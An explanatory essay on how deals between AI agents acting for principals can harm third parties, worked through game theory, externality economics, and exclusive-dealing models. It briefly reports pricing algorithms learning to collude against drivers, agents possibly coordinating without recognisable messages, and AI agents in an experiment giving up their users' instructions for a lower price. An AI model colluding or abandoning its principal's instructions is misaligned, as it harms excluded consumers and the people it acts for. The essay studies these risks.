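# Mixed-Motive Multi-Agent Systems and Harm to Third Parties

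## Agents with partly opposed interests, and the people their deals affect

A mixed-motive multi-agent system is a group of agents whose interests partly coincide and partly conflict. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. A landlord and a tenant form such a system, because both want a lease but they disagree about the rent. Two countries that dispute a border but would both rather avoid war form another.

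Agents with partly opposed interests can often strike a deal, meaning an explicit or tacit agreement that each party prefers to having none. Much of the research on cooperation is about how to reach such deals. But a deal that benefits all its parties can still harm someone who had no say in it and may never have heard of it. Anyone a deal affects who is not a party to it is called a third party. The tools for analysing these cases come from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from welfare economics, which compares outcomes by how well off they leave people.

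### Agents and principals

Many agents act for somebody else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the actor on whose behalf an agent acts, whether an individual, a group or some other entity. A lawyer's client is a principal, and so is a company that uses software to buy freight.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the arrangement with real goods. In December 2025, the company ran a one-week classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then bargained for each of them. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval.

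The sale of a broken folding bike shows these mixed motives. In parallel runs of the market, the same seller's agent sold it to the same buyer's agent for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. Both sides preferred a sale at either price to no sale, but each extra dollar between $38 and $65 benefited the seller at the buyer's expense.

Hardly anyone else had a stake in that bike. When a deal does affect others, agents' loyalty to their principals does not protect them. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. The same is true of third parties, arguably with more force, because unlike the principals they have no agent in the negotiation.

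### Cooperation, competition and what lies between

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how closely the agents' payoffs align. At one end are games of pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'. At the other end are games where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. The many games in between are mixed-motive.

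In the table below, agents A and B each choose X or Y without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| A's choice, B's choice | Pure cooperation | Pure competition | Mixed motives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| X, Y | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Y, X | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| Y, Y | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such change is possible.

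In the cooperation column, X, X and Y, Y are both Nash equilibria. Both agents prefer X, X, so if they have settled on Y, Y, their only problem is coordinating a switch, since neither will move alone. In the competition column, the payoffs always sum to zero, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other and the agents have no reason to make a deal.

The last column is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more from Y (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. So the only Nash equilibrium is Y, Y, which gives each agent 1. Moving to X, X would be a Pareto improvement, giving each agent 3, but each would then be tempted to switch back to Y. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the game as arguably the most important model of social dilemmas.

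Pure competition is rarer than its prominence in AI research suggests. There are 144 distinct games between two players with two options each, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Chess, Go and two-player poker, on which AI researchers built many of their best-known successes, are purely competitive. Pure competition is also almost entirely limited to two players, because in larger groups some pair can usually cooperate, if only against a third player.

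AI agents now bargain in mixed-motive settings more complex than a two-by-two payoff table. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a game in which players negotiate with one another while conquering territory on a map, agents built on language models closed a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations and humans in 73.5%. The humans made more counteroffers and avoided deals that directly helped an opponent. Such closing rates measure how readily agents reach agreement, but they don't measure how the agreements affect anyone else.

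### Harm inside the game and harm outside it

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent's self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. Those who do the harm in a social dilemma also suffer it. In fishing, the usual example, each boat gains by taking more, but all of them lose when the stock collapses. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or an environment with a limited tolerance for pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. All of the agents would have gained if they had restrained one another.

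Suppose we add a bystander, C, to the mixed-motive column. C makes no choices and loses 5 whenever A and B both choose X. A and B might be two petrol stations, where X is a high price and Y is undercutting the competitor, and C might be the drivers who buy the petrol. The stations still get 3 each from X, X, so a deal to keep prices high is still a Pareto improvement *for the two of them*. But by solving their dilemma, the stations lower the total for all three from 1 + 1 = 2, when they undercut each other, to 3 + 3 − 5 = 1.

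Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement depends on whose payoffs one includes. Communicating, building trust and making binding promises is sound advice for the fishing boats, but it does damage when the petrol stations follow it. Dafoe and colleagues give less clear-cut examples of cooperation that harms the people it excludes, such as reputation systems that help criminals trust one another on the dark web, bidders who collude in an auction, and students who share answers in an exam.

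Economists call C's loss a negative externality, which is a cost that an action or deal puts on others and that those who choose it do not bear. A positive externality is a benefit to others, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou developed the idea from earlier work by Alfred Marshall, according to Econlib's short biography, *Arthur Cecil Pigou*. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) reprints a passage in which Pigou described the basic case, where A performs a paid service for B and incidentally renders "services or disservices to other persons". A cannot charge the people who benefit, and nobody can enforce compensation for the people A injures. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou wrote that this happens because industrialists generally care about the private net product of their operations and not the social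 one. Self-interest directs resources well only where the two are the same.

The same contrast applies to a single deal. Its private surplus is the total gain to its parties. Its social surplus is the private surplus plus everyone else's gains, minus their losses. If the two differ, the deal has at least one externality.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which players trade with one another, some with AI assistance. Each completed trade changes what the two traders hold, which shrinks or expands the set of trades open to the player who took no part. That effect is an externality, even though it isn't physical like smoke or noise. Whether it should count as harm when a player loses an opportunity this way is one of several disputes about what the word means.

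### The night trucks

The following example quantifies the gap between private and social surplus. A shipper, meaning a company with goods to move, has an AI agent that buys haulage. A carrier, which owns the trucks, has an agent that sells it. The two agents negotiate a contract for *q* nighttime truck runs a week along a road where 10 households live. The households take no part in the negotiation.

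Such software is already on the market. The logistics company project44 (2026) announced an agent that negotiates contract renewals with carriers on a shipper's behalf. The agent works without case-by-case approval, within limits the shipper sets on things like rates and eligible carriers, and compares carriers on cost, transit time and reliability. Shippers can add their own business rules, but nothing in the announcement concerns people who live along the route.

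Suppose the contract's private surplus, in some unit of money, is 12*q* − *q*². The shape reflects diminishing returns. The first run carries the most urgent freight, and each further run is worth less to the shipper or costs the carrier more. The price per run does not appear in the formula, because whatever the shipper pays the carrier receives, and the payment cancels out of their joint gain. Suppose also that each run costs each household 0.8 in lost sleep and disturbance. Ten households then lose 8 per run, or 8*q* in total. Subtracting the harm from the private surplus gives the social surplus:

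(12*q* − *q*²) − 8*q* = 4*q* − *q*²

| Runs a week (*q*) | Private surplus | Harm to households | Social surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | −12 |
| 7 | 35 | 56 | −21 |

The parties choose six runs. The second column shows that the first run adds 11 to their joint gain, the second adds 9, and so on down to the sixth, which adds 1. A seventh would reduce it by 1. The joint gain, 12*q* − *q*², equals 36 − (*q* − 6)², so it is largest, at 36, when *q* = 6.

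The agents' disagreement over price does not change this result. If they had provisionally agreed on two runs, they would have 20 to divide between them. Moving to six would add 16, and some price would give each side part of that gain. Both agents therefore have a reason to keep negotiating until they reach six.

Two runs are best for everyone taken together. The first run adds 11 to the private surplus and 8 to the harm, a net gain of 3. The second adds 9 and 8, a net gain of 1, and the third adds 7 and 8, a net loss of 1. The algebra gives the same result, since 4*q* − *q*² equals 4 − (*q* − 2)², which has its maximum of 4 at *q* = 2.

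At six runs the parties gain 36 and the households lose 48, so the social surplus is −12, which is worse than having no contract. The social optimum is two runs, because the parties gain more from the first two runs than the households lose. Although the social surplus is positive at two runs, the households still lose 16 between them, so two runs are not a Pareto improvement on a road with no night trucks unless somebody compensates them.

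The numbers are deliberately simple. Real households would differ in how badly they sleep, and the tenth truck of a night might do more or less harm than the first.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds, based on how the agents' goals relate and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

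They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. This is broader than ordinary usage, since it includes the collapse of a fishery, where nobody need have quarrelled, as well as wars and lawsuits.

Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete or act independently. It usually happens in secret and harms someone else. The petrol stations' price agreement is a clear example. Collusion is harder to define among AI systems, because a simple pricing algorithm may have no intention to collude, and because agents may coordinate without exchanging anything a human would recognise as a message.

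Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the desired outcome and greater capability may make the problem worse.

The night-truck example doesn't fit this scheme well. The two agents have different goals, which rules out miscoordination. They have done as well as they can between themselves, so there is no conflict between them. The gains and losses follow the pattern of collusion, but the contract need not be secret or illegal. Nobody wants shippers and carriers to stop trading with each other, and their cooperation is welcome up to two runs a week.

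If the households count as players, the mixed-motive game has twelve agents and the verdict changes. Cutting the contract from six runs to two would save the households 32 and cost the parties 16. If money could change hands, the households could pay the parties an amount between those two figures and leave all twelve agents better off, so six runs is off the Pareto frontier. By Hammond and colleagues' definition, that makes the contract a case of conflict, even though the two agents who negotiated it got what they wanted.

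## What counts as harm to a third party

Almost every deal leaves somebody outside it slightly worse off. A couple who buy a house disappoint the other bidders, and a shop that finds a cheaper supplier stops buying from the old one. The philosophical essay *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (2009) treats such spillovers as the rule. If all of them counted as harm, hardly any trade would be harmless, so the word needs a narrower definition. The night-truck contract is a useful example for finding one, because even its best version, two runs a week, leaves the households worse off by 16.

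### An exact definition

Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, wrote each person's well-being as a function of everyone's consumption, not just their own. In the truck example, a household that has money *m* and hears *q* runs a week has well-being *m* − 0.8*q*. The household decides how to spend *m*, but the shipper and the carrier decide *q*. A negative externality exists when a choice directly lowers the well-being of someone who does not control it, and no price makes those who do control it bear the loss.

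For Arrow the heart of the matter is the missing price. One could treat the noise at each of the ten houses as a separate good. If the parties had to buy all ten goods at 0.8 each, every run would cost them 8 and they would stop at two runs. The trucks would still wake people up. But, as Berta explains in *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (2017), an effect that has a price is no longer an externality in this sense. (Arrow saw little reason to expect such prices to emerge through competition, since each good would have exactly one buyer and one seller.)

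Economists disagree about whether an effect must be unintended to count as an externality. Berta writes that Ezra Mishan, William Baumol and Wallace Oates all tried to restrict the term to accidental side effects. Suppose a carrier sends its trucks past a family's house to make the family sell up and leave. The restricted definition excludes this, even though the trucks disturb the family just as much whatever the carrier's motive. The broader definition seems right for identifying harm to third parties, and motive matters later, in assigning blame.

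Arrow also considered the harder case of people who spend money and effort campaigning against conduct that does not directly affect them, such as other people's private drug use. Taken at face value, their campaigning is evidence that the conduct lowers their well-being. Arrow asked whether everything a person cares about should count as an externality, or whether, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, some preferences about other people's lives should carry no weight in policy. He left the question open. A household that sleeps soundly but hates the idea of night freight fits the mathematical definition as well as one kept awake by the noise, so anyone who wants to count only the second household needs a reason from outside the mathematics.

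### Losses that come through prices

When a new bakery opens and the old one has to cut its prices, the old baker loses money because of other people's choices. Economists usually don't count this kind of loss as harm to a third party. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, describe the traditional distinction between technological externalities, which directly affect someone's well-being or profit, as noise and pollution do, and pecuniary externalities, which affect people only by changing prices.

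The usual reason for the exemption is that gains and losses through prices cancel out. If the old baker sells 100 loaves a day and the price falls from $3.00 to $2.90, the baker loses $10 a day and the customers buying those loaves gain $10. Changes in what people buy hardly matter when the price change is small. A customer who buys an extra loaf only because of the ten-cent cut valued it at between $2.90 and $3.00, and so gains at most ten cents. The households' lost sleep is not offset in this way, because no one else sleeps better as a result.

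Greenwald and Stiglitz spell out the conditions under which the gains and losses cancel: buyers and sellers take prices as given, supply equals demand, and prices reflect what things really cost to provide. The petrol stations that agree to keep prices high violate the first condition. The drivers lose 5, but the stations gain only 4. Nobody gains the remaining 1, which could be the loss to drivers who stayed at home because they would have paid more than the petrol cost to supply but less than the agreed price. So a harm can come entirely through prices and still be a net loss to society.

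The exemption can also fail when insurance is missing, even if nobody has market power. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, built a numerical example with two equally large groups, each producing a different good. There are two equally likely states, one favouring each group's production, and nobody can insure against the state that is bad for them. Each producer therefore hedges by putting some effort into output for the bad state. In equilibrium everyone's expected utility is 1.2091, but it would rise to 1.2106 if everyone hedged less. When the lucky group produces more, its good becomes cheaper relative to the unlucky group's, which shifts purchasing power to the people who are short of it, much as an insurance payout would. No single producer is large enough to change the price, so none takes this benefit into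 account.

The gain is tiny, and the example shows only that such losses are possible. In a second example, with different production possibilities, everyone would gain by taking less risk, so a regulator could not assume in advance whether to encourage or discourage risk-taking. Greenwald and Stiglitz generalised the result to economies with imperfect information or missing markets, which they say includes practically all economies. In these, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. Taken literally, that would leave very little of the exemption. In practice the exemption still seems a sensible default for ordinary competition, because the alternative is to treat every successful business as an injury to its rivals.

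Even if gains and losses cancel out in total, the old baker is still worse off, and may be poorer than the customers. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* discusses separate 2022 papers in which the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson argued that price effects are morally problematic in some way. It rejects both arguments and puts the burden of proof on those who want to regulate such effects.

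Price effects can also lead to double counting. A house on the truck route will sell for less, mostly because future occupants expect to lose sleep. Adding that fall in value to the 0.8 per run would count much of the same harm twice.

### Externalities that efficiency leaves in place

Even among direct effects, not all are worth removing. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, called an externality Pareto-relevant if some change in the activity could make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off. (Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, quotes their definition and traces its origins.)

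At six runs a week, the trucks easily meet this condition, since the households could pay the parties to cut back and everyone would be better off. At two runs, dropping one would cost the parties 9 and spare the households only 8, so the households would not be willing to pay enough to cover the parties' loss. The remaining noise is still an externality, but it is Pareto-irrelevant.

The economics blog Knowledge Problem gives the example of a passer-by who enjoys a neighbour's garden so much that she offers the gardener $20. If he has already planted as much as he wants and $20 doesn't persuade him to plant more, the payment only moves money from her to him. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that there is "not a prima facie case for intervention in all cases" where someone observes an externality.

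"Irrelevant" here means only that no further change could benefit both sides, so it is an unfortunate word for 16 units of lost sleep. The definition also requires that the acting party end up no worse off than it is now. This takes the trucks' present use of the road as the starting point and leaves the households to pay for any improvement. Whether that is the right starting point is a separate question, and the answer changes who appears to be harming whom.

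### Who harms whom

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that economists had framed such cases badly by asking how to restrain A from harming B, because preventing that harm would itself harm A. His example was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would let the doctor work in peace and treat more patients, but the town would have fewer sweets. For Coase, the problem was to avoid the more serious harm. If the contract is for two runs, banning the trucks altogether would spare the households a loss of 16 but cause the shipper and the carrier to lose 20.

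The victim may also be better placed to avoid the damage. In one of Coase's cases, a farmer makes a net $2 from a field where straying cattle destroy $3 worth of crops, so leaving the field unplanted costs less than the damage. Likewise, if soundproof windows cost less than either the lost sleep or the lost truck runs, they are the cheapest remedy, whoever pays for them. Because he held to this symmetry, Coase objected when Buchanan and Stubblebine described his subject as an externality relationship. In a letter that Marciano quotes, he told Buchanan that the right to make noise or smells is a factor of production like any other.

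One reply is that who harms whom depends on who has a right to what. A ban on burglary costs burglars money, but we don't say that householders harm burglars, because householders have a right to their silver and burglars don't. Similarly, if the ten households have a right to quiet nights, the trucks take something from them, while a ban only denies the parties a gain they were never entitled to.

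Coase wrote that people cannot trade until someone has settled who holds which right. His best-known claim, later called the Coase theorem, is about what happens after that if bargaining costs nothing. The disagreement is over what justifies the rights themselves. If a right to quiet is justified because quiet is usually worth more than night freight, then the two harms have to be compared first, and Coase is largely correct. But some rights, such as a right not to be poisoned, may hold however the harms compare. Sleep beside a public road probably falls between these two cases, which is partly why it is difficult to judge.

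Different rights imply different baselines, meaning the situation against which one measures gains and losses. The same contract for two runs looks quite different against each of them:

| Baseline | Households at two runs | Shipper and carrier at two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No night trucks | lose 16 | gain 20 |
| Two runs, as a fair share of the road | no change | no change |
| Six runs, as the parties would choose | gain 32 | lose 16 |

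A baseline can also be what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a rival carrier would have run the same trucks if this one had declined the contract. By this baseline, the households are no worse off. But a definition of harm that finds that neither carrier did harm, whichever one ran the trucks, because each would have replaced the other, is surely incomplete.

### Three tests for an objectionable deal

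The simplest test is whether a deal makes anyone outside it worse off. Two runs fail this test when compared with a road without night trucks, because each household loses 1.6. The parties could pass it by paying each household 1.6, which would use up 16 of their 20 and leave them 4. But the new bakery also fails, as do most useful innovations, so the test is too strict to use without some exemption for competition.

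Under a second test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a deal passes if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they pay anything. Two runs pass, with gains of 20 and losses of 16. Three runs also pass, with gains of 27 and losses of 24, even though the third run adds only 7 in gains and 8 in losses. Anyone applying the test therefore has to compare a deal with the best alternative as well as with no deal.

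The figure of 0.8 could be the most a household would pay to avoid a run, or the least it would accept to put up with one. The second amount is often higher, partly because nobody can pay more than they have. If each household would pay 0.8 but accept no less than 1.5, their combined loss on the second measure is 15 per run. That is more than the 11 that even the first run earns, so the efficient number of runs is zero. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the households already have a right to quiet, so applying the efficiency test requires first deciding what rights they have.

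The third test is whether a deal violates someone's right without their consent. If the households have a right to quiet nights, even one run fails the test unless all ten agree, and one household's refusal can block a contract that would benefit everyone else. If they have no such right, six runs pass, although the households lose 48. The table is based on the assumption that they have the right, and uses 0.8 as the measure of their loss.

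| Is the deal objectionable? | Someone is worse off | Losses exceed gains | Right violated without consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs, no payment | yes | no | yes |
| Two runs, each household paid 1.6 | no | no | only if a household refused |
| Six runs, no payment | yes | yes | yes |
| A new bakery opens | yes | no | no |

The tests disagree about two unpaid runs because efficiency determines only how many trucks should run, not who should bear the harm of 16. One can accept that two runs is the right number and still think the parties owe the households most of the 20 they keep.

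### Harder cases

**Imposed risk.** Suppose each run also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that would cost one household 1,000. At two runs a week, about 99 years in 100 pass without a crash. In those years the risk makes nobody worse off if harm is judged by results, but it makes the household worse off from the first night if harm is judged by prospects. Under the efficiency test, this risk adds an expected loss of 0.1 to each run, which still leaves two runs as the best number, though a household without insurance might reasonably put the figure higher. A right against all risk would rule out driving, so a workable right needs a threshold that somebody has to choose.

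**Lost opportunities.** The truck contract might use capacity that a florist had hoped to hire, just as a trade in *Choose Your Agent* could close off trades for the third player. The florist is no worse off than before, but is worse off than it would have been without the contract. The efficiency test counts the florist's lost gain, and the contract can still pass if the shipper values the trucks more. On most views the florist has no right to the carrier's trucks. The case is different if the shipper hires trucks it doesn't need in order to keep them from a competitor. Competition normally excuses losses like the florist's, but this deal is meant to prevent competition.

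**Future people** cannot consent, and efficiency calculations often shrink their losses. A loss of 100 in fifty years counts as about 61 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and about 23 at 3%. The worse-off test faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large enough project changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. People born because of the project can't say that it made them worse off, since they would not exist without it. The rights test handles future people better. Someone who buries a bomb on a hundred-year timer violates the rights of the people it injures, even if none of them was alive when the timer started.

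A principal whose agent gives up the principal's goal is not a third party. Suppose the shipper tells its agent to buy no runs after midnight, and the agent gives this up for a lower price, as AI agents in an experiment gave up their users' instructions. The shipper is a party to the contract through its agent, so its loss belongs in the private surplus, which has to be calculated from the shipper's own goals and not from the price the agent obtained. If the midnight rule was worth more to the shipper than the discount, the deal may leave it worse off than no deal. Whether the shipper consented depends on how much authority it gave the agent. If the shipper wanted the rule for the sake of the people living along the road, the agent's concession harms them too.

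## How a deal that benefits its parties can cost others more

At six runs a week, the night-truck contract is worth 36 to the shipper and the carrier and costs the households 48. Nobody in the example is malicious or careless, and both agents do what their principals want. The result follows from four fairly ordinary premises:

1. Agents make a deal when each of them does better, by its own goals, than with no deal.
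2. Losses to people outside the deal do not reduce any party's gain.
3. People outside the deal cannot block it or change its terms.
4. Some of the deals that suit the parties best cost outsiders more than they are worth to the parties.

If the private surplus is positive, some price leaves every party better off, so the parties agree. The harm to others does not deter them, and nobody else can stop them. Agents will therefore make some deals with a negative social surplus. How many they make depends on the last premise, which is an empirical question for each kind of trade.

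A remedy has to make at least one of the premises false.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | On the truck route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | Outsiders cannot change the terms | The households offer money for fewer runs |
| Concern built into the agents | Outsiders' losses do not reduce the parties' gains | The agents treat lost sleep as a cost of their own |
| Norms | Outsiders' losses do not reduce the parties' gains | Carriers that wake people lose customers |
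| Taxes and liability | Outsiders' losses do not reduce the parties' gains | Each run costs the parties an extra 8 |
| Caps and bans | Outsiders cannot block the deal | A regulator allows only two runs |

Technology can undermine the last premise, for example by making trucks quieter. Hardly anyone tries to undermine the first, that agents accept deals they gain from, because agents that refused such deals would lose the harmless ones too.

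### Side effects and sources of gain

The noise of the trucks is a side effect. If all ten households moved away, the shipper and the carrier would still gain 36.

The petrol stations, by contrast, gain 4 between them from their price agreement because the drivers lose 5. If the drivers could avoid the higher price, the stations would gain nothing. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations have learned to collude in this way.

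Bribery often works the same way. Suppose an honest builder bids 100 for a city job, which just covers its costs. A second builder, whose costs are 105, bids 115 and pays an official 4 to choose its bid. It makes 10 on the job and keeps 6 after the bribe. The city pays 15 more than it needed to. Of that, the builder and the official share 10, and the other 5 is wasted on the second builder's higher costs. Dafoe and colleagues use the economists' term "rent seeking" for this kind of cooperation, which transfers value from society to the cooperators without producing more.

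If the parties' whole gain comes from other people's losses, the social surplus is zero when the transfer wastes nothing and negative otherwise. So the best number of such deals is normally none, whereas the best number of truck runs is two. The two cases also differ in how the parties respond to remedies. The carrier gains nothing from the noise itself and would happily accept quieter tyres if someone else paid for them. Price-fixers lose money from anything that protects their customers, so they have a reason to resist it and to hide what they are doing.

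Many real deals combine efficiency gains with harm to third parties. A merger can cut two firms' costs and also let them raise prices, and its profitability alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Paying one buyer to shut out a competitor

In exclusive dealing, a seller gets its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. This is a less obvious example of profiting from harm, because the victims can include the customers who sign the contract. American courts have often treated such contracts as a way to keep out competitors. Starting in the 1950s, Chicago school economists argued that keeping out competitors this way could not be profitable, because customers would demand too much to sign.

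Their argument is sound for a single customer. Suppose a café buys its coffee from the only roaster in town. If a second roaster opened, competition would lower the price, so the café would gain 10 and the first roaster would lose 6 in profit. The difference of 4 comes from purchases that the higher price prevents, as with the petrol. The café won't promise to stay with the first roaster for a payment of less than 10, and the roaster won't pay more than 6, so they make no deal.

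*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed how the argument can fail when a new seller needs several customers to cover its costs. Suppose there are two cafés, owned by Alma and Bruno, and the new roaster needs both. It would only just break even with them, so it loses nothing by staying out. One café's signature is enough to keep it out, which is worth 12 to the first roaster, 6 for each café.

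The roaster pays Alma 10 to sign, which covers her loss, and another penny would leave her better off. The roaster keeps its 12, so it is 2 ahead after paying her. Bruno, who signed nothing and received nothing, loses 10. Together, the three are 8 worse off (2 + 0 − 10 = −8). *Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts* explains that theories of this kind depend on part of the loss from a buyer's agreement falling on a third party. A lone café would bear the whole loss from exclusion and charge for it, but when there are two cafés, the roaster has to compensate only one.

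The roaster may not have to compensate either café. If Alma expects Bruno to sign, she also expects the new roaster to stay away whatever she does. She then loses nothing by signing, so she will do it for almost no payment. If Bruno reasons the same way, the roaster gains 12 and the cafés lose 20 between them. Each café is a party to its own contract and a third party to the other's, and both owners would be better off if neither contract existed.

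The roaster doesn't need this pessimism if it approaches the cafés one at a time. Alma knows that refusing would only lead the roaster to pay Bruno 10, so she signs for a token sum.

Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example with 100 customers, of whom the seller must sign 90. Exclusion earns the seller 10 per customer, or 1,000 in all, and costs each customer 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the seller would earn. If the seller has already signed 70 customers at 14 each, however, the 980 it spent can't be recovered, and it needs only 20 of the remaining 30. It would pay 280 for those signatures because exclusion would earn it 300 from the 30 customers. The next customers it approaches know this. Since the seller could get its 20 signatures without them, they gain nothing by refusing, so they sign without payment. Once it is clear that exclusion will succeed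 anyway, the first 70 have no reason to hold out for payment either. The seller can then earn 1,000 while the customers lose 1,400.

Buyers in a laboratory experiment charged more than the theory predicts. In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011), 198 students in Copenhagen played a two-buyer version for money, 20 times each. Exclusion raised the incumbent's payoff from 50 to 500, before any payments to buyers, and cut each buyer's from 500 to 165. Incumbents that made offers to one buyer at a time shut out the competitor more often than those that made offers to both at once. But the incumbents that made offers in turn paid substantial sums where the theory predicted a total payment of 0 or 1. This fits a large body of experiments in which people turn down small offers they consider insulting, so the first premise is only roughly true of people.

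In *Naked Exclusion*, a short reply to later work on their model, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions, and that the facts of the three leading US Supreme Court cases did not meet them. They also said that exclusive dealing often has legitimate purposes, and opposed banning it outright. For example, a roaster that trains a café's staff might reasonably not want them to use that training to sell a competitor's coffee.

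### Segal's general model

The café example is one of a larger group of cases that Segal (1999) modelled in *Contracting with Externalities*. In these cases, one party offers deals to many others, each of whom cares about the deals the rest accept. Segal called the first party the principal and the others agents, but none of them acts on another's behalf, so "proposer" and "recipients" are clearer here. The model covers takeovers, debt restructuring, insurance and patent licensing as well as exclusive dealing.

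Suppose first that the offers are public and the proposer is bound by them. A recipient accepts if the deal is at least as good as refusing while everyone else accepts. The proposer sets each payment so that the recipient is only just willing, which leaves the proposer with:

profit = total surplus of proposer and recipients − the sum of what each recipient would get by refusing

The proposer can therefore gain in two ways, by increasing the total or by making refusal worse. The table below applies the formula to the cafés, with the roaster's profit set to zero if the competitor enters and each café's gain set to zero if the competitor stays out.

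| Cafés that sign | Total surplus | What the cafés would get by refusing | Roaster's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The second signature adds nothing to the total, since the competitor is already staying out. But it means the first café would gain nothing by refusing, which saves the roaster the 10 it would otherwise have to pay.

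With public offers, the inefficiency comes from the effect of deals on those who refuse to sign. If a refuser's payoff does not depend on other people's deals, the proposer cannot worsen it and does best by maximising the total payoff. The proposer tends to make too many deals if they hurt refusers and too few if they help them. Segal proved this for cases where the total payoff depends only on the overall amount of trade and everyone trades in the same units. He also gave a counterexample where those conditions fail and the proposer trades too much even though refusers benefit.

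Private offers cause a different problem, because the proposer can no longer promise one recipient that it won't make a damaging deal with the next. The result then depends on whether one recipient's deal affects the others at the efficient outcome. In one of Segal's examples, rescaled here, a supplier sells crates of fruit to two shops, nobody has any costs, and the shops resell each crate at a price of 12 minus the total number of crates. The three firms together earn the most from six crates, which sell at 6 each and bring in 36. With public offers the supplier sells exactly six, since a shop that refuses has no fruit to sell and earns nothing however much the other buys.

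Now suppose the offers are private and the first shop has agreed to take three crates for 18. The supplier and the second shop care only about their joint earnings. Three more crates would bring them 18, but four and a half would bring 20.25, even though the price falls to 4.5. The first shop would then have paid 18 for crates worth 13.5. Shops that foresee this won't pay so much. The supplier has no reason to change the deals only when each shop takes four crates. The price is then 4, and the firms earn a total of 32 instead of 36.

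Segal would call this outcome inefficient, but it benefits the people who eat the fruit. As the price falls from 6 to 4, their gain, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, rises from 18 to 32. Including their gain, the total rises from 54 to 64. Segal noted that his kind of efficiency has no normative appeal when a deal affects people who take no part in the contracting, and that his policy advice might then be reversed.

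Both sources of inefficiency are present in the café example. The efficient outcome is that nobody signs, but it won't last if offers are private and Alma expects Bruno to refuse, because the roaster can pay her 10 and come out 2 ahead at Bruno's expense. But secrecy can also hinder the roaster. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) showed that fully compensating some buyers in order to exploit the rest no longer works when buyers can't see one another's offers. If Bruno believed that Alma had a contract worth 10, he would sign for a penny, and the roaster would then secretly drop its offer to Alma. Exclusion would work only if each café expected the other to sign.

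Stronger commitments can restore efficiency without helping the people at risk. Suppose the roaster can make each contract depend on everyone's response. It offers to let the competitor in if each café pays it almost 10, and threatens to sign up the other café if either refuses. Both pay, the competitor opens, and the total is 20, the highest possible, but nearly all of it goes to the roaster. In Segal's general result, the proposer likewise chooses the efficient outcome and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Segal doubted that this was realistic for large groups, because a single refusal must change the outcome for everyone, and even a small chance of lost messages can prevent that.

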